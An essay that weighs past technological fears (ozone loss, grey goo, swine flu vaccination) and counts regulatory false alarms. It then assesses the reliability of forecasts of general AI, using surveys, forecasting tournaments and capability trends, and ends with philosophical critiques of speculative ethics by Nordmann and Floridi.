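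Cl + O<sub>3</sub> → ClO + O<sub>2</sub>

ClO + O → Cl + O<sub>2</sub>

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

Nobody had measured any loss of ozone. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said the theory that they destroy ozone was unproven, but promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a danger to health. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. The worry then faded. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences had estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 its estimate was only a few per cent.

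In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this, because none included reactions on the surfaces of icy polar clouds. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC use by the end of the century. At the time, research aircraft were still collecting the measurements that would tie the Antarctic loss to chlorine. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban. Scientists now expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level around the 2060s.

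### Self-replicating machines

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that people would one day build "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that could build objects atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Drexler expected enormous benefits but warned that tough, omnivorous replicators might spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust. This became known as the "grey goo" problem.

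Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a much larger audience with *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay that *Wired* published in April 2000. His job made it hard for readers to take him for an enemy of technology. He argued that the products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, unlike nuclear weapons, might copy themselves. He also argued that small groups might be able to use these technologies with little more than knowledge, without the rare materials and large factories that a nuclear bomb requires. He thought computers powerful enough for intelligent robots could arrive by about 2030. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge.

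Joy argued largely from precedent. He took the Manhattan Project as a warning because its scientists kept working after Germany's defeat, when their original reason was gone. He cited America's decision to give up biological weapons as proof that dangerous technologies can be relinquished. Critics replied that he had described the machines in detail but left out how society reacts to new technologies as they develop.

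The chemist Richard Smalley argued that an assembler could not work because its fingers would themselves be made of atoms. They would be too fat for enough of them to fit where a reaction happens, and too sticky to release the atoms they held. Drexler answered that living cells assemble molecules all the time. This shows that some molecular assembly is possible, but not that anyone could build a general-purpose assembler.

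In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported to the British government that they saw no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future. They focused on manufactured nanoparticles, which companies were already selling and which might harm the lungs. The same year, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories would not need free-roaming replicators. They wrote that a runaway replicator would take deliberate and difficult engineering, and that new weapons were a more serious concern.

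The episode also led some philosophers to question whether ethicists should discuss such distant futures at all. *Against nanoethics*, a blog post about that dispute, cites the physicist Jürgen Altmann's call for an academy report on whether Drexler's kind of manufacturing is a real possibility. By then, people had been debating its consequences for almost twenty years.

### Counting the false alarms

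Five stories can't show how often such fears come true. The nearest thing to a count is in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), a European Environment Agency volume mostly about warnings that authorities wrongly ignored. In one chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner looked for the opposite mistake, where governments regulate harmless things. Critics often say that the precautionary principle, which favours protective action before anyone has proved a threat, leads to this mistake.

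The chapter builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The researchers searched the literature and interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if an authority had regulated the activity because it suspected a risk, and later evidence had shown with at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. They relied on international scientific panels where they could, then national bodies, then journal articles.

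| Verdict | Cases out of 88 |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

One of the 28 real risks was the destruction of the ozone layer, which a 1994 book had presented as a scare. The four genuine false alarms concerned swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease.

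In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected to how the 2007 study sorted its cases. For example, the study treated assumed exposure of children to contaminated soil as evidence that the feared dioxin risks were real, and it took deliberately pessimistic regulatory estimates for true values. He argued that such criteria can classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the search found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but stand by the main finding.

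The 32 "unsettled" cases matter most. If regulators had acted in all of them and every one proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41 per cent of the list. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the count depends on when researchers consider a question closed.

This definition of a false alarm also suits questions about regulation better than questions about attention. It excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which is among the 11 alarms that led to no regulation. Yet large studies found no link, and British vaccination rates fell while parents worried, so anyone asking whether a fear deserved the public's attention would surely count it as a false alarm.

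A list of complaints isn't a random sample of regulations, let alone of fears. The study weakens the critics' case, since nearly a third of the cases they called false alarms were real hazards. But it can't support the chapter's broader claim that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, because nobody counted all the warnings.

Swine flu is the most instructive of the four cases. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at an American army base fell ill with a new strain that resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. An adviser suggested making vaccine and storing it until an epidemic looked more likely. Officials instead chose to vaccinate the whole country, and reached 40 million people. The epidemic never came, but by mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among the vaccinated.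 The fear was reasonable. The trouble came from choosing an irreversible step when a less drastic one was available, although storing the vaccine would have delayed vaccination if the epidemic had arrived.

### How far a precedent reaches

Ethicists who study disputes over new technology describe a recurring argument about precedents. Promoters first announce a revolution to attract money. When critics answer that revolutions have unknown effects, the promoters say that nothing much has changed, since farmers have always altered animals by breeding and soot has always contained nanoparticles. Critics can reply that if the new particles are worrying because they resemble soot, perhaps people should worry more about soot. Both sides can find precedents, and using them this way mainly shifts the burden of proof.

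Another common precedent is the moral objection to contraception and test-tube babies. Most people later got used to both, and it may be fair to predict that they will get used to the next technology as well. That prediction has no bearing on whether the technology is physically dangerous, since people can get used to something that harms them.

People also choose cases whose outcomes they already know. Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, asked a historian about Szilard as part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute investigation into early efforts to avert predicted problems. Szilard is an obvious choice because uranium turned out to sustain the chain reaction he had hoped for and feared. Had no element released enough neutrons, few people would study his patent for lessons. Critics of precaution also select their cases, since a handful of books supplied most of the 88 alleged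 false alarms.

If people take precautions and no disaster follows, the outcome alone can't show whether the worriers or the sceptics were right, because both expected it. To settle the question, someone has to find evidence about the danger itself, as chemists did by measuring chlorine in the stratosphere, or see what happens when the precautions end, as biologists did after 1979.

The five cases also differ in how much people understood at the start. Molina and Rowland knew their chemicals and most of the reactions, while nobody had built a working part of Drexler's machine. Because the fears differ so much, their average success rate would be a poor guide to the next one.

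### Which fears deserved the work?

All five fears depended on a step that nobody was sure of. They differ in how easily anyone could examine it.

| Fear | The doubtful step | How people could check it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1933 | Some element releases enough neutrons | Test the elements | Uranium does |
| Burning air, 1942 | Reactions produce heat faster than air loses it | Calculate with pessimistic figures | They don't |
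| Escaped bacteria, 1974 | Laboratory strains survive and cause disease | Test them on animals in sealed laboratories | Very unlikely in ordinary work |
| Ozone loss, 1974 | CFCs destroy a serious amount of ozone | Measure the stratosphere | They do, fastest over Antarctica |
| Runaway nanomachines, 1986 | Someone can build a general assembler | Only by argument, until someone builds the parts | Nobody has built one |

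The fears worth working on were the ones where a doubter could say what evidence would change their mind, and somebody could get that evidence with reasonable effort. A fear could meet this test and still be wrong. The fear of igniting the atmosphere was a false alarm, but it deserved all the time physicists spent on it. A complete mechanism wasn't necessary either. Szilard lacked one in 1934, but he had a finite search to do, with about ninety elements to try. The grey goo debate had no such search. It deserved a competent review of feasibility, which it got after eighteen years, and until then people could do little except imagine the consequences.

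CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so a government that waited for visible damage before acting would face decades more of it. This strengthens the case for acting on incomplete evidence, although the swine flu campaign shows that the scale of the response still has to fit the evidence.

By this standard, the argument about superintelligence is mixed. The claim that machines pursue badly stated goals resembles Szilard's problem or Berg's, because researchers can test it on existing systems. The intelligence explosion was closer to Drexler's assembler when Good described it in 1965, because no machine could then do any part of the work of designing a better machine.

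## How reliable are forecasts of general AI, and is it still distant?

When Coeckelbergh published *AI Ethics* in 2020, many AI researchers would have agreed with him that general AI was a long way off. In a 2016 survey, their combined estimate was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. The estimates in later surveys were much earlier. That change alone proves little, because people have a poor record of predicting when general AI will arrive, but there is now evidence from existing systems that nobody had in 2020.

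### The record of AI predictions

Simon and Minsky missed their dates, but two famous failures could be bad luck. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a collection of 257 predictions about AI, published from 1950 onwards. Ninety-five gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. He and Sotala then compared the 62 dates from experts with the 33 from journalists, writers and other amateurs.

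The experts whose predictions Armstrong and Sotala studied often disagreed by fifty years. About a third of them (21 of 62) expected AI 16 to 25 years after the time of writing, as did 13 of the 33 amateurs. This gives some support to the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. There is less support for another joke, that researchers expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's lifespan in 55 cases, and in only 12 of these was the predicted date within five years of the expected death.

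Armstrong and Sotala hadn't expected the experts to do well. People become good at judging something when they soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do the next morning. Someone who predicts general AI for 2040 gets no such quick feedback. They also distinguished "grind" from "insight". People can estimate fairly well how long a job will take if it needs only effort and money (grind), but nobody knows how to estimate when someone will have a new idea (insight), such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Many forecasters reasoned that AI would arrive when computers matched some measure of the brain, but they seldom defended the assumption that only grind remained. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) later examined some well-known cases in detail and again found experts overconfident.

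Only 15 of the predictions had failed by 2012, so we can't conclude that general AI is always further off than people think. A 2010 prediction that AI was twenty years away may still come true by 2030. If experts and amateurs favour the same interval, they probably share a habit of mind, so their dates are weak evidence for either an early or a late arrival.

### Do long-range forecasts do better elsewhere?

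Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned a study of how well people do at long-range forecasting in general. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covers 769 forecasts from 16 reports on technology, population, energy and the economy, all looking at least ten years ahead. Mullins's team was able to check 435 of them. They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A prediction made in 1970 for 1990, for example, had to come true between 1984 and 1996.

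By this rule, 152 forecasts (35 per cent) succeeded. Forecasters who extended measured trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time, and those who collected expert opinions succeeded 16 per cent of the time. But nearly all the expert opinions came from one 1964 RAND report, so the lower rate may reflect the quality of that report more than the reliability of experts in general. Its contributors predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984. Because the bazooka had existed since 1942, Mullins's checkers assumed that they must have misread the prediction.

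Events in her sample were as likely to happen before the forecast date as after it. Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, had already reported the same balance for technology alone. So the general forecasting record gives no reason to add twenty years to every forecast to correct for enthusiasm.

Kott and Perconti (2018) reached a much more encouraging result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and had ten senior US Army scientists score their accuracy from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information technologies averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles.

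Most of the difference probably comes from the scoring. Kott and Perconti asked whether the technology existed by 2020, even if it had arrived years earlier. They also allowed partial credit, while Mullins required roughly the right date. People may be quite good at predicting which technologies will come but much worse at predicting when, which would weaken any argument that depends on the date. Kott and Perconti also admit that they didn't count technologies that nobody had predicted, so a forecaster could do well on their test and still miss the most important invention of the period.

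None of this applies straightforwardly to general AI. Assessors can agree more easily on whether a guided mortar round exists than on whether general AI does, and even for such weapons, some of their verdicts took a lot of interpretation. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, found the results difficult to learn from.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a more recent test, a tournament held from June to October 2022 with questions directly about AI. The 169 participants included specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, as well as "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers encouraged participants to change one another's minds.

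They mostly failed to. At the end, the median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38 per cent.

Nobody can check those numbers yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* goes through them. Four concerned AI's progress on tests. This is how likely each group had thought the results that actually occurred:

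| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the superforecasters and the specialists underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their errors. The superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the specialists expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also remained much more expensive than they had forecast.

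The specialists did better on AI, but the results don't show that they are also more likely to be right about extinction. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy and how dangerous they thought AI was. Skill at predicting next year's exam score may not help someone predict whether machines will kill everyone.

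A simple rule that extended the current trend beat the typical individual in the tournament. The institute attributes this partly to its questions, many of which concerned things that change slowly. But the result is consistent with Mullins's finding that forecasts based on trends beat those based on opinion, and anyone predicting when general AI will arrive should at least consider the trend.

### What the surveys ask, and what people answer

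The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals since 2016. It asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, defined as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are asked to assume that science continues without major disruption, so their forecasts exclude delays from events such as a war or a ban.

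In 2016, 352 researchers gave a combined date of 2061 for a 50 per cent chance of general AI. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that 738 researchers gave 2059, only two years earlier despite six years of progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 2,778 researchers gave 2047 in autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, which moved the date forward by twelve years in about one year. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the next survey as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

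The 2023 survey also contains the best reason to distrust all these dates. Some of its questions were about the full automation of labour, meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer was 2116, which is 69 years later than the date for machines that beat people at every task. The two dates should be close together, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task ought to be able to do every job. Perhaps people think of puzzles when they hear "task" and of nurses and plumbers when they hear "occupation". Whatever the reason, the researchers can't all have had a settled expectation before they answered.

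Turning survey answers into a single date takes some judgement. Each respondent gives a few pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that the analyst must fit a curve to each person's pairs and then choose how to combine the curves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of selection bias, because people who are hopeful about AI may be more likely to enter the field and end up in the sample.

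The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a different panel and a different definition. It defines general AI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A footnote gives a different standard, the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, so the panellists may not all have had the same system in mind.

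The institute asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of its panel would agree that general AI exists, and then for the year in which this would happen *if* it did. The median expert answered 80 per cent and 2050, while superforecasters answered 80 per cent and 2047. The condition in the second question is easy to overlook. Someone who quotes 2050 as the date by which experts give general AI an even chance has ignored the 20 per cent chance that the panel would not agree before 2100. Multiplying the experts' two answers, a rough method for medians, gives about a 20 per cent chance by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, which puts an even chance in the later 2050s.

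These are also forecasts of a panel's verdict. A majority of the panel could recognise general AI years late, or declare it too early. The Forecasting Research Institute has had to revise an earlier report that did not clearly distinguish predicting an event from predicting the panel's verdict on it.

| Source and year | What must exist | Condition | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Science continues undisrupted | 2061 |
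| AI Impacts, 2022 | The same | The same | 2059 |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2023 | The same | The same | 2047 |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | The same | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, experts | AI above the 90th percentile in all non-physical occupations | The panel agrees before 2100 that it exists | 2050 |
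| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, superforecasters | The same | The same | 2047 |

Forecasts of much earlier dates are usually for easier targets. Metaculus, a website where members of the public compete to forecast events, runs two questions on general AI. The first is about a "weakly general" system, which has to hold a conversation convincingly, do well on a school mathematics exam, resolve ambiguous pronouns and learn an old video game. The second, stricter question adds a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose the machine, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from instructions. Forecasters expect the weaker system some years before the stronger one, which they tend to expect in the early 2030s. Neither system would have to outperform good professionals in every office occupation.

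The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses an even narrower milestone. It estimates when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning a system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group moved its estimates slightly earlier during 2026. A company could reach this milestone and still need people to decide what to build.

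Differences in definition don't explain all of the spread. The 2023 survey used a more demanding definition than the institute did, since "every task" includes physical ones, yet its date is slightly earlier. The forecasts also came from different people in different years. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of forecasters and finds that all have shortened their estimates in recent years, but none seems especially reliable. If they all did so because of the same few products, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

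### How far the systems have come

METR, a non-profit research organisation, has the best-known measure of the trend. It times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI systems, and finds the task length, measured in human time, at which a system's success rate drops to a chosen level. This length is the system's time horizon. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80 per cent success was an hour and a half. The panel's median forecasts for the end of the year were between 3 and 4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

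The median expert expected a horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, put the doubling time of AI capabilities at roughly four months. If that rate applied here, a three-hour horizon would reach eight hours in less than six months. So either the trend was about to slow sharply or the panel was again underestimating progress.

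METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its present set has too few long tasks, and Mythos had already reached 16 hours at 50 per cent success. The figures also describe software work with a clear goal and a way of checking the result, which makes up very little of a manager's week. And a system that manages a day's work half the time, but only three hours' work four times in five, would frustrate an employer.

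Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, went beyond software and tested AI systems on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, with experienced workers judging the results. In mid-2024 the systems succeeded about 60 per cent of the time at tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025 the rate was above 70 per cent. If the trend holds, systems will succeed 88 to 97 per cent of the time at most text-based tasks by 2030. But success required only "minimally sufficient" quality, well below the standard of a capable professional, and the sample excluded every task that a language model couldn't attempt.

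The most relevant evidence for forecasting an intelligence explosion is how much AI contributes to AI research itself. Pistillo and colleagues, of the safety group Apollo Research, gathered what the companies have disclosed about this. By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude models had written more than 90 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. Anthropic also estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI's researchers were using 5.7 workdays of AI agents' time for each workday of their own.

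The companies produced these figures using their own definitions, and companies that sell AI have a commercial interest in them. METR offers some outside support, judging that internal AI systems were probably helping Anthropic improve its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. That is a large speedup, but well short of an intelligence explosion.

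People also still choose the general direction of research and decide whether to train or release a model. This slows the work, and Anthropic says its Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of the time waiting for a person. If people did a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole process could go only ten times faster, even if machines finished the rest instantly. Companies are under pressure to hand over that last tenth because doing so would remove the limit. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the companies expect to do this in 2027 or 2028.

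Independent forecasters have been more doubtful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to soon make as much progress in two years as it did between 2018 and 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among AI forecasting specialists and 8 per cent among superforecasters. The report adds that researchers' goals are often vague and that it takes a long time to learn whether a new method has improved a model.

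No test score will settle whether a system is general AI. The ARC Prize foundation tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve without special training, so memorised knowledge helps little. When it published its results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it declined to call the model general AI. It was equally cautious in 2024, when an earlier OpenAI model did well on its first set of puzzles. Solving the puzzles is evidence of a flexibility that general AI would need, but a system could have that flexibility and still be unable to run a small business.

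### Why some experts still expect a long wait

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong approach to human-level intelligence. He argues that text carries too little information about how the world works. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in roughly fifty times as much data through the eyes as a large language model has received from text. He expects machines will need to learn a model of the physical world, mostly by watching it, and to plan by predicting the effects of their actions.

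In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, LeCun thinks general AI still requires insight, while people who extend METR's curve assume that grind will be enough. The evidence doesn't settle this. Systems trained largely on text have reached a gold-medal standard in mathematics, which very few forecasters expected by 2025. A lack of experience of the world therefore hasn't held them back everywhere, though it may do so badly in a kitchen or on a building site. This makes LeCun's argument a stronger reason to doubt that machines will soon do every job than to doubt that they will soon do most office work. If he is right that an idea is missing, nobody can say how long it will take to find.

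Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks do well on cases like those in their training data but fail in odd ways on cases that differ from them. He doesn't expect more data to fix this, and would combine networks with programs that reason by explicit rules. The gap between Mythos's horizons at 50 and 80 per cent success is consistent with his view, although people also fail more often at longer tasks. But the 80 per cent horizon has been rising too, and his argument would be stronger if systems were getting better at impressive tasks while staying just as erratic at routine ones.

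Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, is sceptical of an intelligence explosion because, like Thorstad, he has argued that self-improvement may meet diminishing returns. He points out that a chip company already employs thousands of clever people who use the latest computers to design the next ones, yet it has not far outpaced the rest of the world. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence would follow general AI within months, but it has little bearing on when general AI will arrive.

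Where researchers work seems to affect what they expect. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers. Company researchers see systems before the public does, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also work among people who have staked their careers on rapid progress. Twenty-five interviews can't show whether their early access or their surroundings matter more.

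### Distant by which definition?

If "distant" means more than twenty years away, whether general AI is distant at the end of 2026 depends heavily on what counts as general AI.

If "general AI" means only systems that can do most text-based work to a passable standard, the claim that it is distant is no longer credible. Mertens and colleagues found that AI systems could do well over half of such tasks in 2025. Progress would have to stall almost immediately for systems to remain below that standard for two more decades.

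If general AI means a system that does most intellectual tasks about as well as people, it is disputed whether general AI is still distant. Trends in software, mathematics and AI research suggest it could arrive much sooner than that, and forecasters in 2022 underestimated AI's progress even over the next few years. But the measurements come mainly from tasks with clear goals and checkable answers, and LeCun and Marcus give reasons why success on those tasks might not carry over to others. Nobody has shown whether such a system is twenty years away, five years away or already here.

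The Forecasting Research Institute uses a more demanding definition of general AI, and its experts' answers imply that such a system is more likely than not to arrive after 2046. They also imply about a one-in-five chance that it arrives by 2039, so anyone who plans on its being distant is taking a considerable risk even if the experts are right.

The 2023 survey hardly establishes that general AI is distant. The researchers surveyed gave a very distant date, 2116, for machines that could replace people in every occupation, but they gave 2047 when asked about tasks.

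None of these surveys gives a date for superintelligence. People who expect it soon after general AI assume that machines will speed up AI research. The specialist forecasters in the pilot study put the chance of a dramatic speed-up in the next few years at one in five.

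## Is it a mistake to do ethics about technologies that may never exist?

Nobody knows when general AI will arrive, or whether superintelligence will ever follow it. Ethicists faced similar uncertainty twenty years ago about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Some of them discussed immortality and mind-reading machines instead of the nanoparticles that companies were already selling. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, thought this was a mistake. Writers on AI still cite his objection to what critics call speculative ethics, ethical debate about technologies that may never exist.

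### How the "if" disappears

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, described a pattern of reasoning that starts from a mere possibility and ends with a demand for action. His most extreme example concerns ageing:

1. If people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder.
2. Research might one day find a way to stop ageing.
3. So anyone who doubts that the research will succeed is already complicit in murder.

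He accepts the first statement as legitimate. But the third drops the "if" and describes the cure as something people already have and are keeping from others, although nobody has learned anything new about ageing. Another of his examples is the claim that if machines come to act more and more on their own, then we need to change the criminal law to hold them responsible.

Writers seldom drop the "if" so openly. Nordmann cites a policy researcher who dropped it within half a sentence, by describing enhancement technologies as moving from science fiction "into the laboratory, and eventually into the marketplace". A Guardian journalist predicted that people would routinely use brain implants in thirty years, and assured readers that this was not far-fetched because it was the most conservative of a range of scenarios. But a scenario can be the most conservative in its range and still be a wild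 guess.

Exponential curves also make a distant technology look close. According to the draft minutes of a 2006 workshop on brain–computer interfaces, paralysed patients could spell out words at 40 bits per minute, or about five letters a minute, up from 2 bits per minute in 2002. The minutes included a forecast that, at a similar rate of progress, patients might communicate at nearly the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann thought this forecast seemed credible because of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

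The arithmetic is even less reliable than he pointed out. If engineers raised the speed by the same number of bits per minute every year, patients would reach only about 173 bits, or 22 letters, a minute by 2020. If engineers multiplied the speed by the same factor every year, patients would overtake ordinary speech (roughly 750 letters a minute) by about 2013. Two measurements can't show which projection is right, and neither gives the date recorded in the minutes.

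Nordmann also objected that the curve measured the wrong thing. The patients had learned to control a device by concentrating, and controlling it faster would not make it a machine that reads thoughts. Similarly, anyone who extends METR's curve for software tasks to predict an AI that outwits governments needs a further argument.

A loose analogy, like an extrapolated curve, can make radical enhancement look like more of the same. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan, for example, described farming, plumbing and clothes as attempts to transcend human nature. Nordmann answers that plumbing makes the world easier for people with limited bodies but doesn't change those limits.

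### Who has to prove what?

Someone who wants others to act on a danger usually has to show that it is real. Nordmann accuses Bostrom and fellow philosopher Toby Ord of reversing this burden of proof by asking opponents of cognitive enhancement to show that they aren't simply biased towards the status quo. He finds the same reversal in a 2006 essay on AI by Bostrom.

Bostrom argued that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Anyone who described a 2050 without human-level AI, he wrote, was "making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". He concluded that it was important to consider that people might build intelligent machines within fifty years. Nordmann reads this as a jump from "we can't be sure that it won't happen" to "it is as likely as not". He compares it to creationists' demand for equal treatment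 because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution.

That is a harsh reading. Bostrom wrote only that it was unsafe to assume there would be no human-level AI in 2050, which is a much weaker claim than giving AI an even chance. The assumption that there will be none is also a forecast, and anyone who relies on it needs evidence too. But Nordmann is right that the passage he quotes gives no positive reason to expect AI by 2050. If a lack of proof against something were reason enough to take it seriously, people would have to take almost anything seriously.

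Bostrom's conclusion has held up better than his argument for it. If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are roughly right about 2050, anyone planning for that year as if human-level AI will not exist is indeed making a big assumption.

### Checking the trend first

Nordmann thinks people reasoned better about global warming. They satisfied themselves that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it. The claim that the Netherlands will be under water in a few decades if the trend continues is also a conditional about the future. But it led people to ask whether the trend would continue and whether anyone could stop it, rather than to call for an ethics of life under water.

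The contrast is useful but a little too simple, because a well-understood mechanism can take the place of an observed trend. The United States, for example, acted against CFCs before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. The argument about superintelligence has neither a complete trend nor a fully understood mechanism. Researchers have measured progress in present systems, but nobody knows whether self-improvement would make them far more capable than people.

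Nordmann wants ethicists to ask why anyone should accept a particular promise now, rather than what the future will bring. They should ask how credible the promise is, whether it would solve a problem people acknowledge, and what it implies is wrong with life as it is. The evidence needed to answer these questions already exists. If researchers seek money to repair human cells as though the cells were factory machinery, a critic can question that view of human beings without deciding whether the repairs will ever work.

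He also claims that one can recognise reasonable extrapolations without studying the future they describe, for example by noticing that people use them to justify funded research. This makes more sense as a test of which visions deserve scrutiny than of which technologies will work, because people fund hopeless projects too. By that test, superintelligence now deserves scrutiny, since some AI companies say they are trying to build it.

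Nordmann does not object to thought experiments as such. Descartes imagined an evil demon who deceived him about everything he perceived, and philosophers learn from such stories without believing them. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) went further and accepted that speculation is a necessary part of ethics. They asked for less of it, partly because ethicists have limited time, and for more "reality checks".

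Nordmann and Rip's example was the worry that brain implants would expose private thoughts. Ethicists had noticed the rapid advances in tiny sensors and assumed similar progress in linguistics and neurophysiology, which usually advance much more slowly. Meanwhile, they mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease that can also alter moods and even personalities. Nordmann and Rip also noticed that when ethicists debate a technology's consequences, they lend credibility to its promised power, so its most visionary promoters are the first to ask for an ethical debate.

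### The teapot and the turkey

Luciano Floridi makes a similar objection about superintelligence itself in *Ultraintelligent Machines* (2022). He grants that we would be in deep trouble if an ultraintelligent machine appeared. But he adds that we would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared, and that this gives nobody a reason to prepare for them.

Floridi thinks believers in superintelligence exploit two meanings of "could". An earthquake could happen in Japan, where people have good reason to expect one. A relative you have never heard of could have just left you $10 million, but only in the sense that the idea involves no contradiction. Floridi puts superintelligence in the second group, along with the philosopher Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot, which orbits the sun and is too small for any telescope to detect. People shouldn't believe in the teapot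 even though nobody can disprove it.

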